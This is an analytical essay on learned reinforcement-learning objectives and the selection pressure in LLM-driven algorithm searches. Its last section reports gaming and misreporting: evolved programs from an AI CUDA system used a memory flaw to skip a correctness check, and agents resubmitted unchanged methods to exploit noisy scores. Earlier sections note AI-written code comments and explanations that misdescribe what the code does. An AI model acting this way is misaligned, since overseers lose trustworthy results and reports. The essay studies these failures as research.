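A reader can find the flaws in VAD-CFR, such as limits that never take effect, by working through its code, whereas a neural objective leaves the reader with only a list of weights. Researchers were discovering neural objectives before language models could write useful objectives as code, and a large recent example, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Code is easier to understand in some ways, but how much it helps depends on what the reader wants to know.

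### Two ways to train an objective

A neural objective takes in a learner's experience and outputs a loss or a target. The outer loop usually adjusts the objective's weights, φ, with meta-gradients or evolution strategies.

Meta-gradients use calculus to estimate how a change in the objective would affect the learner's return. Suppose a learner has one parameter θ, now equal to 1, and the objective changes it to θ + φ·g. With φ = 0.1 and g = 2, the new value is 1.2. If the return near that point rises by 5 for every unit of θ, then raising φ by 0.01 would raise the new θ by 0.02 and the return by 0.1, so the search raises φ. With real networks, the full calculation goes back through every update the learner made. That takes a lot of memory, so researchers usually go back only a few updates, which biases the result.

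Evolution strategies need no calculus. The search tries slightly altered weights, trains a learner with each version, and compares the returns. If φ = 0.6 gives a return of 105 and φ = 0.4 gives 95, the estimated slope at 0.5 is (105 − 95)/0.2 = 50, so the search raises φ. With many weights, it alters all of them at once in random directions ε and estimates the slope as

average of F(φ + σε) · ε/σ

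where F is the outer score and σ is the size of the alterations. Alfano and colleagues used this method for their preference losses.

### Learned Policy Gradient

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) used meta-gradients to find a complete update rule called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). In every state, an agent trained with LPG outputs its action probabilities and 30 other numbers. Nobody specified what these numbers should mean, whereas DQN's designers chose to have agents predict returns.

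LPG is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory. It goes through the agent's last 20 steps in reverse order. Its inputs at each step are the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's 30 predictions for the current state and for the next. It outputs a number for how much more or less likely the action should become, and targets for the 30 predictions.

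The search used 15 simple environments, mostly grid worlds and chains of choices with delayed rewards. LPG beat A2C, the older actor-critic method, on most of them. A variant that used ordinary value estimates in place of the free predictions did much worse.

To find out what the 30 predicted numbers represented, the researchers fixed a policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only those numbers. Some became large around rewarding squares, and the large values then spread to neighbouring squares, as value estimates do under bootstrapping. A small network could recover the true values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from ordinary value estimates. It could also recover values for smaller discount factors, which a single value estimate doesn't capture. When the researchers started from two different sets of random predictions, LPG brought both to almost the same result, though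 this isn't guaranteed.

This analysis showed what agents learn to predict under LPG, but not how LPG's weights produce the targets. It also gave no way to predict where LPG would work. The search used no Atari games, yet agents trained with LPG beat human players on 14 of them. On another game, training settled early on a poor strategy, and LPG performed worse than A2C overall.

### DiscoRL

Junhyuk Oh also led DiscoRL, which uses the same approach on a much larger scale. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment. One shared network set the targets for the agents' actions and predictions, and meta-gradients improved the network.

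The first rule, Disco57, came from the 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark. The researchers tested it on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30, then added those to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which neither search had used. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several hard benchmarks, and that the rules improved with more numerous and varied training environments.

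Oh and colleagues analysed the predictions and found that these capture important events in the fairly near future, such as large rewards and how random the agent's own choices will be. The researchers consider these meanings new. As with LPG, the analysis shows what the agents predict, but a person still couldn't write down the rule that turns experience into targets.

The search also took a lot of computation. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best version. Gaspard, an independent researcher, ran a much smaller search of the same kind on randomly generated games. For comparison, he trained new agents on six familiar tasks with the released Disco103 rule and with DQN.

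| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| LunarLander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

On Breakout, one of the games used to discover it, Disco103 did hardly better than the untrained rule, which is a network with random weights. This doesn't refute the published results, because Gaspard's agents were small, saw the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for 4 million steps, far fewer than in the original work. But a user could not have told from Disco103's weights that, under these conditions, it would work on Qbert and fail on Breakout.

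### A neural objective rewritten as a formula

A smaller neural objective was much easier to understand. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) kept most of PPO and searched only for the part that limits each update.

PPO uses two quantities for every action taken. The ratio r is the action's current probability divided by its probability before the update. The advantage A is how much better the action was than the policy's average, rescaled within each batch. Training maximizes the average of

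r·A − f(r, A)

where f, the drift function, penalizes large changes. With PPO's common setting, f removes any further gain once a good action (positive A) has become 20% more likely or a bad one 20% less likely.

An existing theory proves that the algorithm improves with every update and converges to the best policy if f is never negative, is zero at r = 1, and is flat there. The proof assumes exact updates, which training only approximates. The researchers built their network so that it meets these conditions whatever its weights are. A neural objective can therefore have a proof even if nobody understands its weights, while VAD-CFR is readable but no longer has one.

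Lu and colleagues started the network close to PPO's drift function and trained it with evolution strategies on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. With 32 altered versions in each of 672 generations, this took about 21,500 training runs. The result, which they called Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), outperformed PPO on most of the other robots they tested.

Since the network depends on only two quantities, the researchers could plot its behaviour on a heat map. For each r and A, the map showed the slope of r·A − f, which is the direction and strength of the push on the action's probability. Two features stood out:

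- A good action continues to get a push after PPO would have stopped, but the push weakens as the action becomes more likely.
- Once a bad action has become much less likely, the push reverses and makes it more likely again. The policy therefore keeps trying actions that have looked bad so far.

The map also had sharp spikes near r = 1. Adding them to the formula didn't improve performance, so the researchers left them out as probable side effects of the network's design. Their formula is

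f = max(0, u − 2·tanh(u/2)) for A ≥ 0, with u = (r − 1)·A

f = max(0, v − 0.6·tanh(v/0.6)) for A < 0, with v = A·log r

They named it Discovered Policy Optimisation. Its abbreviation, DPO, is the same as that of direct preference optimization, which is unrelated.

Readers can use the formula to calculate what the heat map shows. When an action has doubled in probability, the push is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 but only 0.28 for an advantage of 4. The formula gives less weight to extremely good results, which Lu and colleagues suggest may be errors by the critic. For a bad action with an advantage of −1, the push reverses when the action's probability has fallen to about 56% of its earlier value.

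In tests with ten seeds per task, the formula performed as well as the network. This is good evidence that the researchers had found the features that matter. They also expected both features to keep the policy's actions varied, and on Ant the actions stayed more varied than under PPO.

This success depended on the problem being small. Lu and colleagues deliberately gave the network few inputs, partly so that they could analyse it. A heat map can show two quantities, but LPG and DiscoRL process whole sequences and many predictions at once, which are harder to plot. The formula also doesn't match the network exactly. It is a readable objective for someone who trains with it, but only a well-supported guess about what the network does.

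### Five methods compared

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues compared neural objectives with code directly. They used five methods to produce learning algorithms:

- Black-box learning trains a network, with meta-gradients for LPG and evolution strategies for the others.
- Same-size distillation trains a second network of the same size to copy the first one's outputs.
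- Smaller distillation does this with layers half as wide.
- Symbolic distillation evolves a formula that copies the network's outputs.
- Language model proposal has OpenAI's o3-mini write code, using the search procedure from DiscoPOP.

They applied these methods to LPO, LPG and three optimisers. An optimiser turns gradients into changes to the weights during training. The simplest of the three, No Features, takes in a parameter, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. The other two are versions of OPEN, an optimiser from an earlier study, one with memory and one without. OPEN also takes in information such as the layer's depth, how active the neuron is and how far training has progressed.

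Most searches used either the Ant robot or four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. The researchers then tested the discovered objectives on those tasks and on others, including three more robots, pole balancing and a survival game. LPG was trained on grid worlds and then transferred to MinAtar.

| What the search learned | Best on training tasks | Best on other tasks | Code from o3-mini |
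|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | The neural versions and the symbolic copy, about equal | Code from o3-mini | Clearly worse on training tasks |
| No Features optimiser | Code from o3-mini | Code from o3-mini | Best overall |
| OPEN without memory | Neural versions | Neural versions | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | Original network | Code from o3-mini | Very similar to Adam, a standard optimiser |
| LPG | Not compared | Distilled networks, by an uncertain margin | Not tried |

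No method did best on every task. The original networks sometimes overfitted their training tasks, and a copy of the same size occasionally did better on other tasks. Code from o3-mini did well on unfamiliar tasks when it stayed close to a standard algorithm. The researchers tested every result with 16 seeds but ran each search only once because of the cost, so luck in the search may explain some of the differences.

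The code also had an advantage in the optimiser tests. Goldie and colleagues tuned its learning rate, which scales every update, separately for each task, including the unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that this amounts to some practice on the test tasks.

Searching with a language model took by far the least compute. It typically evaluates tens of algorithms, while black-box learning needs thousands of training runs. Distillation needs no extra runs, because the copy learns from artificial inputs. The researchers left out evolving formulas directly because it would have taken too much compute. An earlier search of that kind, which produced the optimiser Lion, evaluated 30,000 functions.

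### The need for a starting algorithm

Goldie and colleagues conclude that a language model needs a good algorithm to start from. For LPO they gave o3-mini the code for PPO, and for the optimisers they gave it plain gradient descent or Adam. They did not try this approach on LPG, because they knew of no published algorithm that works with predictions that have no defined meaning.

Neural searches benefit from a good starting point too. When Lu and colleagues trained a drift function without starting it near PPO, it did much worse than LPO after two days on 350 processors. The claim may also be too strong for newer language models. When Sygkounas and colleagues forbade the standard mechanisms, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus still wrote update rules that produced learning, although the rules did poorly on several tasks.

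The number of inputs may not be the only cause of the failure on OPEN. According to the prompt, the running average labelled 0.9 gives a weight of 0.9 to the newest gradient. That description is probably wrong, because the code for Adam in the separate prompt for OPEN with memory only makes sense if 0.9 is the weight on the old average. But o3-mini was given the same description for No Features and did well, so this mistake alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

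### What the printed programs do

The researchers published the winning programs, so anyone can check how readable they are. The two drift functions that o3-mini wrote both use the logarithm of r, PPO's 20% limit and the advantage. Goldie and colleagues describe them as very similar to each other and related to PPO, and think this is why they work well on unfamiliar tasks.

But the two functions behave very differently. The table gives the push, calculated from the code, for a good action (advantage 1) as it becomes more likely and for a bad action (advantage −1) as it becomes less likely.

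| Drift function | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Stops at r = 1.2 | Stops at r = 0.8 |
| Discovered Policy Optimisation | Fades but never quite stops | Reverses below r = 0.56 |
| o3-mini, search on Ant | Never falls below 40% of full strength | Reverses below r = 0.60 |
| o3-mini, search on MinAtar | Reverses above r = 1.19 | Never stops |

The function from Ant therefore resembles Discovered Policy Optimisation more than PPO. It has both features that Lu and colleagues found on their heat map, although neither appears in o3-mini's explanation. The function from MinAtar places no limit on how far an update can suppress a bad action. It multiplies a positive penalty by the advantage and then replaces negative results with zero, which removes the penalty whenever the advantage is negative. The comment on that line describes it only as enforcing non-negativity.

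On OPEN, the code helps explain the failure. One of o3-mini's programs multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth. Depth runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the last layer never learns. The program also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which makes the update ten million times larger for an inactive neuron. The example in the prompt divides by the same quantity, so o3-mini may have copied the idea.

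Symbolic distillation gives formulas that are harder to read but sometimes just as informative. The formula distilled from LPO includes 0.80² divided by 0.50, which is 1.28. For small changes in the probability of a moderately good action, the formula simplifies to about 4.8·(log r)², which simply penalizes any change in that probability.

The symbolic copy of OPEN from Ant simplifies to a constant of −0.00041 plus random noise. It does not include the sign of the gradient, so it gives an optimiser no information about which way to move a weight. The researchers noticed that such copies were almost constant and suspect that there were too many inputs for the search to work. They did not try symbolic distillation on algorithms with memory, because a window of 20 steps would have required more than 380 variables.

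### How the researchers judged interpretability

Goldie and colleagues also rated the five methods on cost, interpretability and scalability (how well a method handles many inputs and long training runs).

| Method | Interpretability | Scalability | Samples needed | Speed of search | Speed in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model proposal | Good | Medium | Few | Fast | Fast |
| Symbolic distillation | Medium | Bad | None extra | Medium to slow | Fast |
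| Smaller distillation | Bad | Good | None extra | Medium | Medium |
| Same-size distillation | Bad | Good | None extra | Slow | Slow |
| Black-box learning | Bad | Best | Many | Slow | Slow |

The researchers rated interpretability by their own subjective judgment and did not ask other people to read the algorithms or predict their behavior. They rated code from a language model above symbolic formulas because the code comes with the model's explanation in ordinary language, while the formulas contain many unexplained constants.

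That is a weak reason to trust the code. GPT-4 misdescribed its changes in both Eureka and DiscoPOP, and the comment in the MinAtar function doesn't mention that the penalty disappears for bad actions. A reader who relies on explanations may be misled without realizing it, so a rating of the code alone would have been more useful.

The ratings also apply to whole methods, although the number of inputs affects readability at least as much. All the neural versions of LPO are rated bad, yet the paper plots every one of them on a heat map like Lu's. For a function of two quantities, a plot can reveal more than code. A plot of the MinAtar function would make the missing limit for bad actions obvious.

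### Reading the formula

Code and neural networks are easier to compare if we split legibility into three abilities: reading the formula, predicting its effect on training, and knowing what the trained policy pursues.

The formula is clearly easier to read when the objective is written as code than when it is a neural network. A patient reader can work out exactly what o3-mini's drift functions compute, but nobody has done the same for LPG or DiscoRL. LPO became readable only after researchers plotted it, chose the features that mattered and tested a replacement.

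But readers still have to examine the code carefully. Goldie and colleagues published both drift functions and still described them as similar. As searches produce longer programs, careful reading takes longer, and people are more likely to rely on names and comments.

### Predicting the effect on training

Code is most useful for spotting failures and helps less with predicting what happens in training. If an optimiser ignores the sign of the gradient, a reader can see from the code, without running it, that it cannot learn properly. Readers can also use code to explain a disappointing result. Li and colleagues saw from the unchanged components of RLDiscover's Ant program that the search had stalled.

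It is much harder to tell from code whether an unusual objective will work. DiscoPOP, for example, starts by pushing the model towards the rejected answers, but it usually trains well. The formula gives the direction of a single push, while the result depends on millions of pushes that interact through a network.

Experiments with several agents show that such predictions are limited even for a familiar algorithm. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) trained pairs of agents to deliver soup together in a small simulated kitchen, using either MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, or Disco103. MAPPO's agents scored 18.5 with their training partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Disco103's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

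Luo and Li call their findings laws, which is too strong for results from a few simulated tasks. The two methods also used different networks and stored experience differently, so the update rule may not explain the whole gap. Still, the researchers had to run experiments to find out how PPO's agents would cope with new partners, just as they did for the neural rule, even though PPO's formula has been public for years.

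To test this kind of legibility directly, researchers could show people the code, a heat map or just the weights, and ask them to predict training results before any runs. Goldie and colleagues had most of the material for such a test, including working and failed algorithms of each type.

### Knowing what the trained policy pursues

Reading an objective is not enough to know what the trained policy pursues, because the policy is a neural network even when the objective is code. Gaspard judged these policies by their returns, as did Goldie and colleagues. Lu and colleagues also measured how varied the actions were on Ant. Neither measure shows what a policy pursues. Two policies can earn the same return in training for different reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

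The soup experiment comes closest to showing this. With unfamiliar partners, MAPPO's agents collided with or blocked the other agent 28% of the time, compared with 13% for Disco103's. MAPPO's agents had learned habits that worked only with their usual partners, and their high scores with those partners had hidden the problem. Reading PPO's formula more closely would not have revealed it, because the formula contains nothing about partners or kitchens.

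Knowing an objective's inputs is more useful than being able to read its formula for understanding what a policy will learn to seek. Discovered Policy Optimisation and the LPO network both depend only on the ratio and the advantage, so neither can favour a particular object or place. Whatever the policy learns to seek must therefore come from the reward, the environment and the way the policy network generalises.

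LPG does not receive the agent's observations or the identity of its actions as inputs. Oh and colleagues think this makes it hard for LPG to absorb biases from its training environments, though they warn that a rule learned from data could still absorb them. The programs in RLDiscover can use observations to change the reward. They are much easier to read than LPG, but they have more ways to alter what an agent pursues.

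## How strong the selection on discovered objectives is

Selection on an outer score is limited to the proposed programs. If a language model writes one reward function and researchers use it whatever its score, there is no selection pressure. Selection grows stronger with more candidates, but only slowly, and noise in the scores weakens it.

### The best of N proposals

In the simplest case, a language model writes N programs independently from the same prompt, and researchers keep the one with the highest score. Let u be a program's rank, the share of the model's possible programs that score lower. A single program is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of N programs has a rank below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N. The best program is therefore N·u^(N−1) times as likely as a single program to have rank u.

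With N = 100, that ratio is 100 at the very top, 37 at the 99th percentile and 0.6 at the 95th. The KL divergence, which RLHF uses to measure how far a model has drifted from its reference, is the winner's average of the logarithm of this ratio:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The result is in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The shift is about 5.2 bits for N = 100 and 7.2 bits for N = 400. Once N is large, each doubling of the number of candidates adds about one bit.

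The table shows the formula's results for the searches described so far and for the search that found Lion, an optimiser published in 2023. It was an evolutionary search that randomly edited short symbolic programs.

| Search | Candidates | Training runs per candidate | Shift if all candidates were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMEN | 30 | 3 | 3.5 bits |
| POISE | 63 | 1 | 4.6 bits |
| Eureka, one run | 80 | 1 | 4.9 bits |
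| DiscoPOP | About 100 | 1 | 5.2 bits |
| RLDiscover | 230 | 1, then 2 more for about 18 and 3 more for 5 | 6.4 bits |
| Evolved update rules | 240 | 25 | 6.5 bits |
| Eureka, all five runs on a task | 400 | 1 | 7.2 bits |
| Lion | 30,000 per seed | Quick supervised training | 13.4 bits |

The figure of 240 assumes that the search for update rules produced 24 new rules per generation in total. That search used about 6,000 training runs, compared with about 280 for RLDiscover, although the two tried almost the same number of programs.

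Lion's search could be so large because supervised learning needs no simulated environment. According to Goldie and colleagues, the search needed 30,000 evaluations even though it started from hand-designed optimisers. Lion's 13.4 bits measure the distance from random edits, most of which are useless, while DiscoPOP's 5.2 bits measure the distance from what GPT-4 would have written without selection. A program can be good with little selection if the model's first attempts are good.

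### Proposals that depend on earlier scores

The formula is exact only when proposals are independent and their scores never tie. With N such proposals, a program's chance of winning is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single proposal. If GPT-4 writes a certain kind of loss once in a million attempts, a search with 100 independent samples has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of returning it.

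Feedback removes that limit. Sygkounas and colleagues tell the model to work out from the scores and error messages which mechanism is failing, and then redesign it. After reading this feedback, a model may immediately write something it would almost never have written from the first prompt.

The amount of selection in a Eureka run is uncertain. Each of its five rounds picks the best of 16 programs, which amounts to 2.6 bits of selection. If every round added the full 2.6 bits, the total would be about 13 bits instead of 4.9. But the extra rounds would add much less if GPT-4 failed to use the feedback or made the program worse.

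Repetition reduces the shift. Li and colleagues report that an average of 18% of the programs generated for RLDiscover were duplicates, and up to 30% in some runs. (Removing 18% of a budget of 240 would leave 197 programs, not 230, so the figures don't quite agree.) Their check compares code structure, so it would miss duplicates that compute the same thing in different ways. Small variations on the Huber loss also offer much less choice than the same number of different ideas.

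Open-weight models allow a more direct measurement because researchers can see the probability of every token. They could compare the winning program's probability under the first prompt with its probability under the prompt that produced it. The difference would show how much the feedback had changed the model's proposals, separately from the effect of choosing among them.

### Many small adjustments to a neural objective

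Picking one program out of 100 can transfer at most log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information from the scores to the chosen program. The search for a neural objective can transfer far more, because it repeatedly tests the objective and adjusts all its weights.

With evolution strategies, every score in a generation, even a low one, affects the next set of weights. Learned Policy Optimisation, the neural version of PPO's drift function, took about 21,500 training runs. If each run contributed one bit of information, the total would be more than 3,000 times what a choice among 100 programs can provide. Much of this information is noise, but it accumulates in the weights over hundreds of generations.

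Meta-gradients adjust the weights more directly, since each update gives every weight its own direction and step size, but this doesn't guarantee a better objective. Goldie and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution often found better algorithms than meta-gradients, and they note that some meta-learning experiments need thousands of months of specialised processor time.

Apart from its inputs and architecture, nearly everything in a neural objective that starts from random weights comes from optimizing the outer score. When a language model writes the objective as code, most of the content comes from algorithms in its training data, and the search uses the score to choose which variation to keep. A flaw in the outer score can therefore affect every learned part of a neural objective, whereas a search over 100 programs can exploit the flaw only if one of those programs happens to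 do so.

### How noise inflates the winner

In the calculation so far, the program with the highest score is the best one. At the other extreme, all the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. Keeping the program with the highest score is then the same as picking one at random. Its score is still impressive, but the choice doesn't shift the programs at all, whatever the formula gives.

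In a simulation, 100 candidates each have a true score of 50 and get one measurement, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 4. The expected maximum of 100 such draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores 60 on average. In 90% of repetitions it scores between 57.6 and 63.1. If the winner were retrained with new seeds, its new scores would average 50.

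The lead of the top loss in the DiscoPOP search is close to what chance alone could produce. Two models trained with the same DPO recipe differed by 0.078 on MT-Bench, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.055 for a single score, though one pair gives only a crude estimate. With that much noise, the best of just ten losses exactly as good as DPO would be expected to score about 0.085 above DPO's true level. The search's top loss, DBAQL, led DPO by 0.090 and then scored below it on AlpacaEval.

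Real candidates differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 3 and the noise still has a standard deviation of 4. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 100 candidates scores 12.5 points above the average. Only 36% of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the winner's expected true lead is 4.5 points and the other 8 points are luck.

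A team with enough compute for 100 training runs could instead test 25 candidates four times each. That halves the noise and raises the winner's expected true lead to 4.9 points. This may help explain why, for PPO, a version of RLDiscover that fully trained at most 43 candidates beat the staged search on both tasks. By the formula, 43 candidates give a shift of only 4.0 bits, but a larger share of that shift is towards programs that are really better. The benefit has limits, since for SAC the same computing budget allowed only 13 fully trained candidates, or 2.4 bits, and that version did worse than the staged search on average.

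When Li and colleagues retrained their PPO and DQN champions, most of the scores fell, by up to 0.071 on their fitness scale. Three seeds are not always enough to check a score. Their evolved program for MountainCar either reaches the goal, with a return of about −130, or fails with a return of exactly −200. In a test with ten seeds, it succeeded eight times and averaged −144.9. In an earlier test with three seeds, it failed twice and averaged −178.6. At a success rate of 80%, about one in ten three-seed tests will include at least two failures.

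MountainCar's fitness scale also weakens selection, even without noise. The worst possible return, −200, maps to a fitness of 0.908, and the evolved program's average return maps to 0.937. Going from never reaching the goal to reaching it in eight runs out of ten therefore raises fitness by only 3%. A change that took the program from no successes to success in half its runs would barely reach the 2% threshold in RLDiscover's bandit.

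### Plain sampling compared with evolution

If most of the quality comes from the model's proposals, a complicated search should add little to plain sampling. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this with two simple methods in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*.

- Independent sampling sends the same prompt to the language model many times and keeps the best program. The best-of-N formula applies directly here.
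- Sequential sampling generates 20 programs, then puts three of those that ran, along with their scores, into the prompt for the next 20. It repeats this for ten generations and then starts again from nothing. The three programs are a random choice, so high scorers have no better chance of appearing in the prompt.

The researchers compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One problem is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method had $20 per problem to spend on language models. The researchers also tested heuristics for hard optimization problems and entries to Kaggle's machine learning competitions. For Kaggle, they compared the methods with AIDE, a system built for such competitions.

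| Domain | Rival | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Optimization heuristics | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Kaggle competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Each method tied on two of the mathematical problems. Independent sampling won two and lost five, so it was competitive but not better. Sequential sampling won four and lost three. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, and a second run could have changed some of these results. However, they also adjusted several of its settings because with its default settings it was not competitive.

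The prompt made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three out of three runs with its usual expert hints, but in one out of three with a minimal prompt. Both simple methods found worse packings with the expert prompt than without it. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the expert prompt's writers had tailored it to ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes. When two search methods use different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

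The results depended even more on what the programs could change. For one inequality, the usual formulation searches over functions with four adjustable coefficients, and every method reached the same bound of 0.3521, where lower is better. The researchers then allowed eight coefficients and rescaled the functions to avoid numerical errors. Every method then reached 0.3482, which extra selection could not have found within the original formulation.

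The closest parallel among discovered objectives is LIMEN's hard grid task, where searching over rewards alone failed because the policy's observations lacked the necessary information. DiscoPOP and RLDiscover likewise depend on which functions people chose to make editable.

None of the domains that Gideoni and colleagues tested involved reward functions or reinforcement learning algorithms. They describe Eureka as similar to their sequential method, but Eureka puts the highest-scoring program into the next prompt, while their method chooses one at random. Their mathematical programs also run for at most five minutes and produce answers that a computer can check exactly, whereas training a robot takes longer and gives noisier scores. More closely related evidence is mixed. Feedback made no difference for Eureka with 80 candidates in the BIRD tests, but it made a large difference for LIMEN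 with 30 candidates.

### Noisy scores for agent scaffolds

Gideoni and colleagues' fourth domain is closer to reinforcement learning in that its scores are very noisy. The task was to evolve a scaffold, a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question. A simple scaffold asks the same question five times and returns the most common answer.

The searches tested each scaffold three times on each of the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The final test used AIME 2025. The researchers compared independent sampling with ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, another system for designing scaffolds. All three methods chose scaffolds whose accuracy dropped by more than 10% on the new questions. The accuracy of majority voting, which involved no search, dropped by about 5%, so harder questions explain part of the decline but not all of it. On AIME 2025, all three chosen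 scaffolds did worse than majority voting.

When the researchers repeated the evaluation ten times, the chosen scaffolds also scored lower on the original questions. These questions were the same as before, so the searches had picked scaffolds whose earlier scores were high by chance. The apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling disappeared too, and each was about equally likely to beat the other in a single run.

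The selection effect is roughly as large as the arithmetic predicts. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts at each question. With three attempts, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points. Independent sampling tried 50 scaffolds. If all 50 were equally good, the one with the highest score would look about 5 points better than it was.

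Their remedy resembles RLDiscover's staged evaluation. Every scaffold gets a brief test, and the top 20% get a more thorough one, which takes about half the resources of testing all of them thoroughly. They also replace the comparison of averages with the probability that one run of a scaffold beats a single run of each of its rivals. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that continued to perform well on the new questions. It performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which a person could write in a few lines of code.

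### Training the model that writes the candidates

Eureka, DiscoPOP and RLDiscover keep the language model's weights fixed, so the scores affect the model only through its prompt. Selection pressure can become much stronger if the scores also train the model.

When a model is trained on the outer score, the score affects which programs the model writes as well as which one is selected, and the changes accumulate. Suppose the model uses a certain trick in one program out of 1,000. A batch of 100 programs then has about a 10% chance of containing it. If the trick scores well and training makes it ten times as common, the chance for the next batch is 63%. Another tenfold increase makes it almost certain.

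*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called EvoTune. It evolves short Python programs for three problems: packing items into bins, finding a short route through many cities, and fitting blocks onto a grid. For each prompt, EvoTune splits the working programs into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half, then randomly pairs programs from one half with programs from the other. It also pairs programs that failed with programs that worked. The language model then trains on these pairs with a version of DPO, the loss that DiscoPOP was designed to improve.

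EvoTune and an ordinary evolutionary search each had a budget of up to 22,400 programs. With three small language models and ten seeds each, EvoTune's 50 best programs were better on average on every problem. For bin packing with the smallest model, they used on average 3.21% more bins than the ideal number on new test cases, compared with 3.77% without training. On the route problem the advantage was tiny, 2.566% against 2.572%. The equal budgets don't count the extra computing power EvoTune used for training.

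Stronger pressure improved the average program in nearly every run, but improving the best programs took careful tuning. A model that has learned to write reliably decent programs may stop writing the unusual ones that an evolutionary search needs. Surina and colleagues countered this with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, in a form that discourages the model from dropping kinds of programs it used to write. They also restarted each round of training from the original weights, using good programs from the whole search. The number of different scores in the database helped them notice when training had begun to overfit.

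*CALM* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea using GRPO, the algorithm that POISE tries to improve. It trained about 1% of the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model during a search with 2,000 queries. The table shows how far the resulting programs fell short of the reference solutions, averaged over three runs. In the orienteering problem, a traveller has to collect as many points as possible on a route of limited length.

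| Version | Bin packing | Orienteering |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained during the search | 0.71% | 17.41% |
| Small model, no training | 1.78% | 19.89% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no training | 0.82% | 19.13% |
| Small model, trained directly on performance | 1.24% | 21.30% |

Training on the scores was thus enough to lift the small model above GPT-4o-mini, which was the stronger model to begin with.

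The researchers also had to design a reward for training the model. The last row shows that rewarding it for the raw performance of its programs made results on orienteering worse than no training at all. Part of a program's performance comes from the earlier programs in the prompt, and the model should not get credit for those. CALM therefore gives a positive reward only when a new program beats the best one in its prompt. It penalizes programs that score lower or merely match the performance of an earlier one.

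Huang and colleagues also tested EvoTune on bin packing and found it no better than a standard rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with enough room. But competing methods typically had about 2,000 evaluations on this task, and Surina and colleagues report no results for fewer than 9,600 programs. Training the proposer may help only after a long search.

Both systems evolved heuristics for optimization puzzles, not rewards, losses or update rules. The compute needed to test training objectives is an obvious obstacle to using the same approach on them. Testing a DiscoPOP candidate took half an hour on eight GPUs, so testing 22,400 would take about 90,000 GPU-hours. RLDiscover's nine-minute screening runs would reduce that to about 3,500, which a well-funded laboratory could afford, but the model would then train on the noisiest scores in the whole process.

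### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A search can also find candidates that score well by exploiting flaws in the evaluation. In February 2025, Sakana AI acknowledged that some programs from its AI CUDA Engineer, a system that evolves code for graphics processors, had used a memory flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. The programs were meant to speed up existing calculations, not to serve as training objectives.

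The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used to reduce faults in language models come closer, because the training methods they wrote could include new losses. Some of them cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method, which exploits the inflation described above. The best score from ten submissions of the same method will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations too high. However, these agents cheated in how they used the evaluation, not in the code of a loss.

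For rewards, losses and update rules, the clearest problems are milder. The winning GRPO variant gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty, and LIMEN's observations for the robot arm include the target's future path. Both use something that the outer score doesn't measure, but neither tampers with the evaluator. Li and colleagues reported no reward hacking in RLDiscover's champions, but did not give their criteria.

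How easily an objective could tamper with its evaluation depends on where its code runs. A loss function is needed only during training, so researchers can save the trained weights and test them in a separate process that never loads the candidate's code. That isn't possible for LIMEN's observation programs or RLDiscover's state encoding, because the policy needs them to act, including during the test. Giving a function a fixed list of inputs is also weak protection by itself, because a Python function can open files or change other parts of the running program unless researchers isolate it.

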